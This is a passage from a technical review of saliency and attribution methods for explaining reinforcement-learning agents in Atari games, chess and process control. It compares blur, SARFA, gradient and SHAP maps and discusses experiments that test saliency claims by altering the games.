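Greydanus and colleagues objected to the kind of change a gradient describes, though they accepted that gradients are quick to compute and have a clear mathematical meaning. A game frame has thousands of pixels, and the gradient is the direction in which changing all of them together moves the output fastest. A step in that direction tends to produce a frame unlike any in the real game. Blurring a small region is a more natural change, which in Pong, for example, smears the ball over nearby pixels.

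For a frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j),$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell-shaped spot, highest at the chosen location, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The agents had a memory, so their output depended on all the frames so far, $I_{1:t}$. The saliency score is

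$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2 ,$$

where $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. The symbol $\pi_u$ stands for the *logits*, the raw action scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. A second map puts the agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, in place of $\pi_u$.

The difference inside the formula approximates a derivative in one direction, towards the blurred frame. Greydanus and colleagues suspected that this restriction makes the maps easier to read. However, the score can be large even when the policy has not changed. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if a blur raises all six logits in a six-action game by 1, the score is 3 but the agent behaves exactly as before. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities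 did.

### What the blur maps showed

Their agents beat human scores in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. The maps showed that, as the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle strongly affected the policy, while blurring the ball had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from watching games that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

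The ball may also score low because the agent remembers it. The method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent's memory still holds the ball's earlier path, and the map looks the same whether the agent ignores the ball or remembers it. The conclusion is also about a strategy that unfolds over many steps, but each map measured the response at a single step. Later researchers tested claims of this kind by changing the game itself.

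Greydanus and colleagues got firmer evidence from a test in which they knew the right answer. They added a row of "hint" pixels to the top of each frame to encode an expert agent's preferred move, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents received random hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play. The blur maps clearly separated the groups in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright for the agents that relied on them. This is good evidence that the method can find an input that drives individual actions. The paper compares blurring with gradients only by eye, so the test does not show that blurring works better.

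The researchers also showed 31 students videos of the two kinds of Breakout agent, first without maps and then with them. The number who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 11 to 18, and the number who picked the hint-reading agent fell from 15 to 8. Some of the change may be due to the second viewing, and no student saw a gradient map.

The maps also helped the researchers find faults in weak agents. In MsPacman, the policy hardly responded to the ghosts, which led them to notice that it received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They also shrank the memory vector by 1% at each step to see when memory mattered. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warned that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

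### Explaining one chess move

The blur score adds up changes over all actions, so it can highlight things that have little to do with the action the agent took. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Explain Your Move* with a chess position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's queen takes no part in the tactic, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. Removing a certain black pawn also changes the policy as a whole, because it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

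Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the agent's *Q-values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays on as usual. To explain the chosen move $\hat a$, the method removes one piece, which gives a new state $s'$, and then takes three steps.

The first step measures *specificity*. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares, and the method takes the fall in the chosen move's share:

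$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

If all moves lose the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. The next step measures *relevance*. It leaves out the chosen move, computes the shares $P_{\text{rem}}$ of the remaining moves before and after the removal, and measures how far they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

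$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)} .$$

$K$ is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing and approaches 0 if it changes a lot. Finally, the score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

To see the differences, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays A.

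| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Fall in $Q$ of A | Half the squared change over all moves | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moves get worse | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A gets worse | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only C gets better | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The squared change, which is the blur score applied to Q-values, ranks the piece that supports move A last, while SARFA ranks it first. The relevance term has a moderate effect in the bottom row, where the score would be 0.59 with $K=1$. Whether the piece in that row deserves a lower score is also debatable. The agent plays C once the piece is removed, so the piece fully explains why the agent chose A over C. SARFA is designed to identify only what makes A itself good, which is a narrower question.

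Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles. Three experts, all rated above 2200 Elo, marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each puzzle, and the majority vote decided which pieces counted. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92, meaning roughly that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one 92% of the time. SARFA did better than both the blur-type score and the plain fall in $Q(s,\hat a)$, a method from 2018. The harmonic mean also did better than either term alone and better than the other combinations they tried. When they removed a random unmarked piece, the AUC stayed at 0.92.

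Huber and colleagues point out that this test measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. But in a puzzle with one correct move, experts and a strong program probably depend on the same pieces, so the result is some evidence of faithfulness to a single move. The result provides no evidence about gradients, because the version of Stockfish tested searches through possible moves and scores positions by heuristics, and so has no network to differentiate.

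Forty weaker players (rated 1600 to 2000) also solved puzzles with and without maps. They got 72% right with SARFA, 57% with no map, 41% with the blur-type maps and 25% with the maps of the fall in $Q$. The paper's text describes the last type of map as marginally better than no map, but its table shows the opposite. Since a map of the pieces behind the winning move is a hint, these scores measure how useful the maps were as hints.

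Puri and colleagues list several limits of their method. It only removes pieces, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. It can create positions that could not occur in a game, and it misses joint effects because it removes pieces one at a time. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) addresses joint effects by adapting SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to divide an engine's evaluation among the pieces. This explains how good the position is for each side, so White's queen, which SARFA deliberately ignores, would presumably receive a large share.

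### Five perturbation methods on four games

When Huber and colleagues compared perturbation methods on Atari, the difference between explaining a position and explaining a move became central. They trained a Deep Q-Network, which outputs one Q-value per action, on each of MsPacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Because a Q-value depends on both the state and the action, they also measured the *advantage*, the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. If three actions have Q-values of 50, 49 and 48, nearly all of each value comes from the state, and the choice depends on differences of 1. The first action's advantage is 1, the same as it would be with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0.

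They tested these methods:

- *Occlusion* covers a square patch with one colour and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- *Noise Sensitivity* is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, with Q-values in place of logits.
- *RISE* covers many random parts of the frame at once and averages the results.
- *LIME* divides the frame into segments, deletes random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.
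- SARFA can use either blurred or blacked-out circles.

In the parameter-randomisation test, most of the maps changed a good deal, as they should. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. Filling the circles with black instead of blurring them made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, fixed the problem. Huber and colleagues think the original score picks up a general disturbance across all outputs, and simple algebra supports this. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by a vector $h$ and the output weights are $W$, the score is $\tfrac12\|Wh\|^2$. For random weights this is, on average, proportional to the squared length of $h$, so the map still shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer even though the weights that choose the action have been randomised. LIME also did badly on one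 of the three similarity measures, but probably only because its segments have the same sharp borders before and after randomisation.

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues covered the frame with either black or random pixels, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. Their preprint gives these average scores for the black cover. The LIME scores are for SLIC, one of the three segmentation methods they tried, and the last column is for a map of random numbers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

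| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| MsPacman, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
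| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

SARFA has the best advantage score in every game except Breakout, and occlusion does very well on Q-values. The MsPacman maps show why. Every other method frequently highlighted the score display at the edge of the screen, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. The display is a good guide to how well the game is going, but the player does not need it to choose a direction.

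Much of this order disappeared when the cover was random pixels. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map had a higher advantage score than any of the methods. Huber and colleagues then changed the alterations to grey patches for occlusion and blur for SARFA. Occlusion's Q-value score in MsPacman rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and SARFA's advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12. But with these settings, both methods fell to about the level of a random map when the cover was black. The choice of colour or blur therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Each map describes the agent's response to a particular alteration, and it scores well when the test uses a similar one.

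Some scores are also high enough to call for caution. The researchers divided each Q-value by the value for the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 3.08 suggests that partly uncovered frames often received much higher Q-values than the complete frame. These higher values raise the score, but a network that assigns a higher Q-value to a half-black screen than to the actual game is probably just reacting to an unfamiliar image. Scores also varied widely between states, and each game had only one trained agent.

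Neither test let the game continue from an altered frame, and the benchmark included no gradient method. Huber and colleagues observe that most perturbation maps depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient maps in a study by Adebayo and colleagues, but that study used image classifiers.

### What gradients offer

Computing a plain gradient at the real frame requires no choice of patch size, colour or blur radius. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find reasonable ones for their methods, and warned that adjusting settings until the maps look sensible can produce convincing maps that misrepresent the agent.

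Gradient maps also take less computation than perturbation maps, needing only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Greydanus and colleagues blurred an 80-by-80-pixel frame at every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map required running the network on 256 altered frames. On the graphics card that Huber and colleagues used, a map took about 11 seconds with one-pixel occlusion patches and 22 seconds with the smallest blur, although doubling the patch size or radius cut this drastically. RISE with 3,000 masks took 5 seconds, and the slowest version of LIME took 34. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) timed both kinds of map on a simulated driving task rather than on Atari. The blur map took 0.97 seconds and the gradient map 0.0021. The car's camera took a picture every 0.05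 seconds, so it had taken about 19 more pictures by the time the blur map for one was ready.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) gave the fullest defence of gradients for game-playing agents in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They applied six gradient-based methods to agents that played Breakout and Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots fish and collects divers. They agreed with Greydanus and colleagues about the plain gradient, which they found too noisy for debugging, but Guided Backpropagation gave clear and stable maps for all their agents.

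Gradient maps helped the researchers find real faults in their agents. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as well as a normal agent, but its gradients revealed a problem. Its network computed the value of the state and the advantage of each action in separate branches, and the gradients in the value branch were strong but chaotic. The researchers then found that they had connected one layer wrongly and merged the branches wrongly. Another agent did not learn at all, and its gradients were zero from the output back to the input. By checking each layer, they found that learning stopped at a particular type of memory layer, which they replaced. Gradients are well suited to this kind of debugging because training also passes derivatives back through the layers, and learning stops at the point where those derivatives stop.

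Rosynski and colleagues were less successful at explaining actions. They expected Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse map for a chosen output, to highlight a fish when the submarine moved towards or away from it, but they found no visible connection between the highlighted features and the action. They noted that an agent may detect the oxygen gauge without having learned what to do when oxygen runs low.

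They also argued that Guided Backpropagation's failure in the randomisation test does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their evidence was how the maps looked in recorded games. None of the experiments they list randomised the weights, so the objection remains unanswered until someone runs that test on these agents. They also claimed that one agent would cope badly if fish appeared at other depths. That claim is about whole games, but they inferred it from the maps and did not test it.

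### Training a policy to have clean gradients

Xing and colleagues took a different approach and changed the policy to make its gradient maps cleaner. They began with a trained policy $\pi_t$ and made blur maps for a sample of its frames. Then they trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[M^{\text{blur}}_i\le\lambda\big]\,M^{\text{grad}}_i\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

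Here $M^{\text{blur}}$ is the old policy's blur map and $M^{\text{grad}}$ is the new policy's gradient map, both scaled so that the highest value is 1. The bracketed condition equals 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere, with $\lambda=0.1$. The first term penalises the new policy's gradient wherever blurring had little effect on the old policy, and the second keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old policy's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

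The only numerical test of the maps used a small grid world in which a red agent has to fetch a green object. The researchers assumed that the agent and object are important and empty squares are not. On 10,000 frames, the plain gradient's AUC rose from 0.840 for the old policy to 0.997 for the new one, compared with 0.989 for blur-based perturbation maps of the old policy. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.993 on the old policy without retraining. For Breakout there are only pictures, in which the new maps mainly highlight the ball and paddle.

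These tests compare maps of single frames with what a person would expect to matter, and a clean map can pass them for the wrong reason. Each policy's gradient map, including the old policy's noisy one, exactly describes how that policy responds to tiny changes, so the maps differ because the policies do. Other results in the paper suggest that the noise at least partly reflected how the old policy behaved. Xing and colleagues attacked both policies with small input changes designed to cause mistakes and measured performance over whole runs, 50 in the grid world and 20 in the driving task. The new policy withstood the attacks much better. The old one evidently responded to changes that a person would barely notice, which a cleaner map of it would have hidden.

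Resemblance to a blur map is no better as a standard, since the benchmark on four games showed that such maps depend heavily on the alteration used. The penalty also flattens the policy only around the training frames, so larger changes may still have large effects. Checking this would require altering the supposedly unimportant regions by realistic amounts and rerunning the new policy. Its good scores over whole runs show that it plays well, but they don't show whether its maps explain how it plays.

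## Atari agents: testing a saliency claim by changing the game

Researchers can directly check what a saliency map seems to show by changing the game and letting the agent keep playing, but few of the early papers did this. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour across 11 of them.

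| Kind of map | Claims | Tested by experiment | Explain behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 0 | 19 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Attention | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Object | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All four kinds | 46 | 3 | 40 |

An object map is made by hiding one recognised object at a time and measuring the change in Q-values. An attention map comes from a network with a built-in attention mechanism. The totals depend heavily on two papers. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), by Zhao Yang and three colleagues, supplied 17 of the 21 gradient claims, and Greydanus and colleagues supplied eight of the 11 perturbation claims. Counting papers instead of claims gives a similar result, since only two of the 11 papers tested any claim.

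Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three tests. They suspected their MsPacman agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a familiar route. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down. The agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them.

Atrey and colleagues also judged many of the claims unfalsifiable, though they gave no count. Their example is a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not "mistaken" anything. One could make the claim testable by predicting that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position. The claim that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target is harder to make testable. Other claims on the list are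 easy to test. For example, if the Enduro agent recognises dawn from the colour of the sky, recolouring the sky should change when the agent gets ready to race.

### Turning a reading into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in three parts, each of which can be wrong separately: some concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For example, "The agent aims at tunnels" becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball there".

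The next step is to alter the game itself. A blur changes pixels but not the game's state, and can produce a frame the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ToyBox*. A researcher can pause a Toybox game, edit its state and resume play, and the game then draws the altered frame normally. The edit should leave the concept in question intact. For example, sliding the wall of bricks sideways still leaves a tunnel, but moving the player may change several relevant things at once.

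Finally, they compared the saliency of the object before and after the edit, using gradient, blur and object maps. They reasoned that if the agent has learned the concept, saliency should follow the object wherever it goes. This assumes that the agent treats equivalent situations alike, which a learned policy may not do.

### Breakout tunnels

In Breakout, a player who clears a column of bricks can send the ball through the gap, where it bounces along the top and removes many bricks quickly. Maps of a trained agent often light up around such a tunnel, and several papers had taken this as a sign that agents aim there. Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to move with the tunnel and stay about as strong. It was weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern, and neither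 did mirroring the whole scene. (They give these results as plots, without summary figures.)

This is good evidence that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because they did not measure where the agent hit the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels on the right and ignore those on the left, and an accurate saliency map of that agent would also change when the bricks moved.

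Foley and colleagues had tested the behaviour directly, with different agents. For each brick, they set up a tunnel that was complete except for that brick and gave the agent 30 attempts to knock it out. An agent that exploits tunnels should knock the brick out quickly wherever it is, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Whatever the layout of the bricks, an agent trained for 10 million steps tended to hit the ball to the right side, and one trained for 50 million steps tended to hit it to the centre column. Both played well, with average scores of 407 and 777 out of a possible 864. These results, obtained without saliency maps, are stronger evidence against a general tunnel strategy than the changes in saliency are.

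### The score in Amidar

Amidar is a simpler relative of Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's sprite. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might be using the score to tell where it is in the game and choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. If saliency reflected how the agent used the score, saliency and reward should have changed together.

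The reward changed, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each type of map.

| Alteration to the displayed score | Object | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random value every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
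| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, and for all three gradient correlations. These p-values are weak evidence because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, and neighbouring steps of a game are not. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero once an agent had died, which alone could create some correlation with reward. The sizes of the correlations are more informative, and even the largest, 0.286, means that changes in reward account for about 8% of the variation in saliency.

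So the amount of saliency poorly predicted how much each alteration would hurt the agent's play. But the score apparently did matter, as the maps indicated, since altering it worsened play over whole games. Comparing this with the effect of altering a low-saliency region would have strengthened the evidence, because an agent may also play badly when anything on the screen looks unfamiliar.

### Nearby enemies

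Enemies close to the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them and keep away. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of all five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or further away. If the claim were true, saliency should be negatively correlated with distance.

| Map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving the enemies |
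|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

(The paper prints −0.298 for one enemy's object map in ordinary play, but the accompanying p-value fits −0.030, so the table above leaves the printed figure out.)

The researchers conclude that saliency and distance are unrelated. This is too strong for the blur maps in ordinary play, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps when they were closer. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. That is the better test, because in ordinary play distance changes along with much else on the screen. The gradient result is hard to interpret because the table gives zero for every slope, correlation and p-value, whereas a genuine slope of zero would have a p-value of 1. The regression probably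 had nothing to fit, for example because the saliency never varied.

The experiment did not count collisions, so it leaves open whether the agent avoids enemies. Testing this takes some care because, as Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *Toybox*, the original game's enemies seem to follow a fixed list of positions, so an enemy that a researcher moves jumps back to its route at the next step. The team therefore built versions in which enemies turn at random or chase the player.

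### A correct map with a wrong reading

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an *exploratory* tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses, and not an *explanatory* one. But none of their three cases shows a map that was wrong about the network. In Breakout, blur and gradient maps can both be correct in every frame even if the agent does not aim for tunnels. The error was in the human interpretation, which attributed a goal to the agent that the maps did not measure. Showing that a map itself was wrong would require comparing it with the network's actual response in the same frame, or randomising the weights as Adebayo and colleagues did.

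In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), importance maps for a Pong agent marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent aimed the ball past its opponent. The agent easily beat that opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the researchers made the opponent invisible. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that an agent that relies on this correlation will miss the ball if the opponent starts to behave differently. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they could not show whether the agent was aiming past the paddle or using it to locate the ball.

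Some interpretations of saliency maps hold up when tested. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used blur maps on an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog and found high saliency on the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent advances through a level. Agents that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward in training. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Researchers can also test an interpretation by changing the agent instead of the game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the researchers edited the weights of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game, to blind it to particular hazards, then checked which hazards made it fail.

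"Exploratory" therefore seems the right word for claims about strategy. It may be too harsh for the simpler claim that an agent depends on something on the screen, which held up for the Sonic scoreboard and apparently for the Amidar score. Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses because the behaviour looked atypical, interesting or popular, so their three cases cannot show how often such interpretations fail. Giving agents objects instead of pixels does not remove the need for tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that object-based agents coped better mainly with visual changes to Atari games, and still relied on shortcuts when the researchers changed how the games worked.

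### Following saliency through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this criticism by pairing maps with behavioural experiments. Their "attention" is just the share of saliency that falls on each object. The main method is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, continuing down to the pixels:

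$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}q_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to it. The researchers add up the relevance of the pixels in each object and average over 50 frames. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights and not from the pictures.

They chose LRP because it put most relevance on objects, whereas gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps put more than 60% on the background in their version of Pong. That makes LRP convenient but no more faithful. For the games they used a variant that passes back only positive contributions, much like Guided Backpropagation, so it helps that they repeated the main comparisons with the other three methods. But there they measured effects on the last hidden layer, not the action, so the maps may include disturbances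 that would not change the agent's action.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers trained ten agents to play Breakout with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict future reward, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. All four saliency methods showed the strong emphasis on bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play whole games. At some points during training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, which the Amidar experiment lacked, the researchers changed the colour of a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall, and this made no measurable difference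 to any of the agents.

The two results are compatible. Saliency failed to predict which of several alterations would most harm one Amidar agent, but it did predict which Breakout agents a single alteration would harm. Because there were only four algorithms and they differ in many ways, Beylier and colleagues also varied one setting within DQN, the number of past steps stored for reuse in training. Storing more steps raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60% and made the agents more vulnerable to the colour change, though the effect on vulnerability was less pronounced for QR-DQN.

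Their Pong experiment added a second ball, which was worth nothing in one version and earned the agent a point for returning it in another. Agents attended more to the first ball when the second was worthless, and more to the second when it earned a point. In 100 trials where they could reach only one ball, they more often went for the one they attended to more. Most of this was predictable from the rewards alone. The more useful finding is that agents also gave some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went after it. The opponent's paddle in these games always moves to the height of the first ball, so the profiles are ambiguous in the same way as the earlier Pong maps.

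The profile also partly reflects object size. Before any training, doubling the ball's size substantially increased the attention it received. This affects comparisons between objects within one profile, but not comparisons between agents on the same frames.

The evidence is weakest for a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. The agent relied more on the sense of its own joints and muscles than on sight, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to buttons that never moved. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm and found more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). Plain gradient maps differed in the same direction, but that test was inconclusive. The new agents had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the original ones, so the groups differed in skill as well as in whether the buttons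 moved. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they miss.

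## Controllers with few inputs: process control and benchmark tests

In the Atari experiments, researchers had to translate highlighted pixels into statements about balls, bricks and enemies, and several claims went wrong at that step. A factory controller usually receives a short list of measurements, such as a pressure or a flow rate. Its attributions need no such translation, and an engineer can judge whether they make physical sense. SHAP is a common choice for controllers with few inputs, and Saulières lists its use in controllers for traffic lights, cranes, power-grid emergencies, and heating and ventilation.

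*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains the recommended pressure and roll speed for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. The recommendations come from an optimiser rather than a learned policy, but the explanation takes the same form. In one example, the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. The method attributed a fall of 3.5 bar to a request for coarser product and a rise of 0.5 bar to coarser ore. The baseline was the machine's previous operating point, which is a more natural choice than a black frame is for camera images.

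They computed these values from gradients along the path between the two operating points (*GradientSHAP*) and compared them with values from *KernelSHAP*, which runs the optimiser on many altered inputs. Across 72 pairs of operating points, the two sets of values correlated above 0.99 for all but one of the single-valued inputs. This suggests that the recommendations respond almost linearly to changes of this size. The paper's headline speedup of more than 40 times is relative to KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples, but the paper also reports that about 100 samples are enough, which brings the speedup closer to five times. The method assumes that the recommended settings are away from their limits, so it does not cover a saturated controller.

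### Seven explainers, four measures

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison on learned policies, with one agent trained in each of six environments. Four of the environments have named inputs: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart (4 inputs), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game (520). In the other two, Breakout and Pong, the agent plays from images.

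Three of the seven explainers use gradients: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, which passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. Three others use perturbations: SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and a version of LIME for tabular data. The team developed the seventh, TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy's actions and then computes SHAP values for the trees. Its explanations are therefore faithful to the policy only to the extent that the trees imitate it accurately.

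Four measures test fidelity. Each varies with $K$, the number of inputs altered, and its score is the area under its curve over all values of $K$.

- *AIM* (accuracy on important features masked) sets the $K$ highest-ranked inputs to zero and records how often the policy still chooses the same action. A low score means that the policy needed those inputs.
- *AUM* does the same to the $K$ lowest-ranked inputs. A high score means that the policy could do without them.
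- *PGI* (prediction gap on important feature perturbation) adds a little random noise to the $K$ highest-ranked inputs and averages the change in the policy's output, $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$. A high score means that the output is sensitive to them.
- *PGU* adds the noise to the $K$ lowest-ranked inputs, so a low score is good.

The scores for Cart Pole show how much the choice of measure matters.

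| Explainer | Uses gradients | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | no | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | yes | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| GradientSHAP | yes | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| SARFA | no | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
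| Blur | no | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| TabularLIME | no | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

A random ranking would on average give equal AIM and AUM, and equal PGI and PGU, so each pair of scores has a built-in baseline. TabularSHAP does very well on masking, but noise on the inputs it ranks lowest changes the output more than noise on those it ranks highest. TabularLIME shows the opposite pattern. Across all four environments with named inputs, TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight masking comparisons. In the eight noise comparisons, TabularLIME had the best score in four, the gradient methods in three and TabularSHAP in one.

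Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's noise scores to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces. A simpler explanation is that the two pairs measure different things. Adding a little noise tests the local slope, whereas zeroing an input removes its whole contribution, and these can rank inputs in opposite orders, as they did for the lane-keeping car. The trees also learned only which action the policy chose, so they contain little information about how much its output changes when the choice stays the same.

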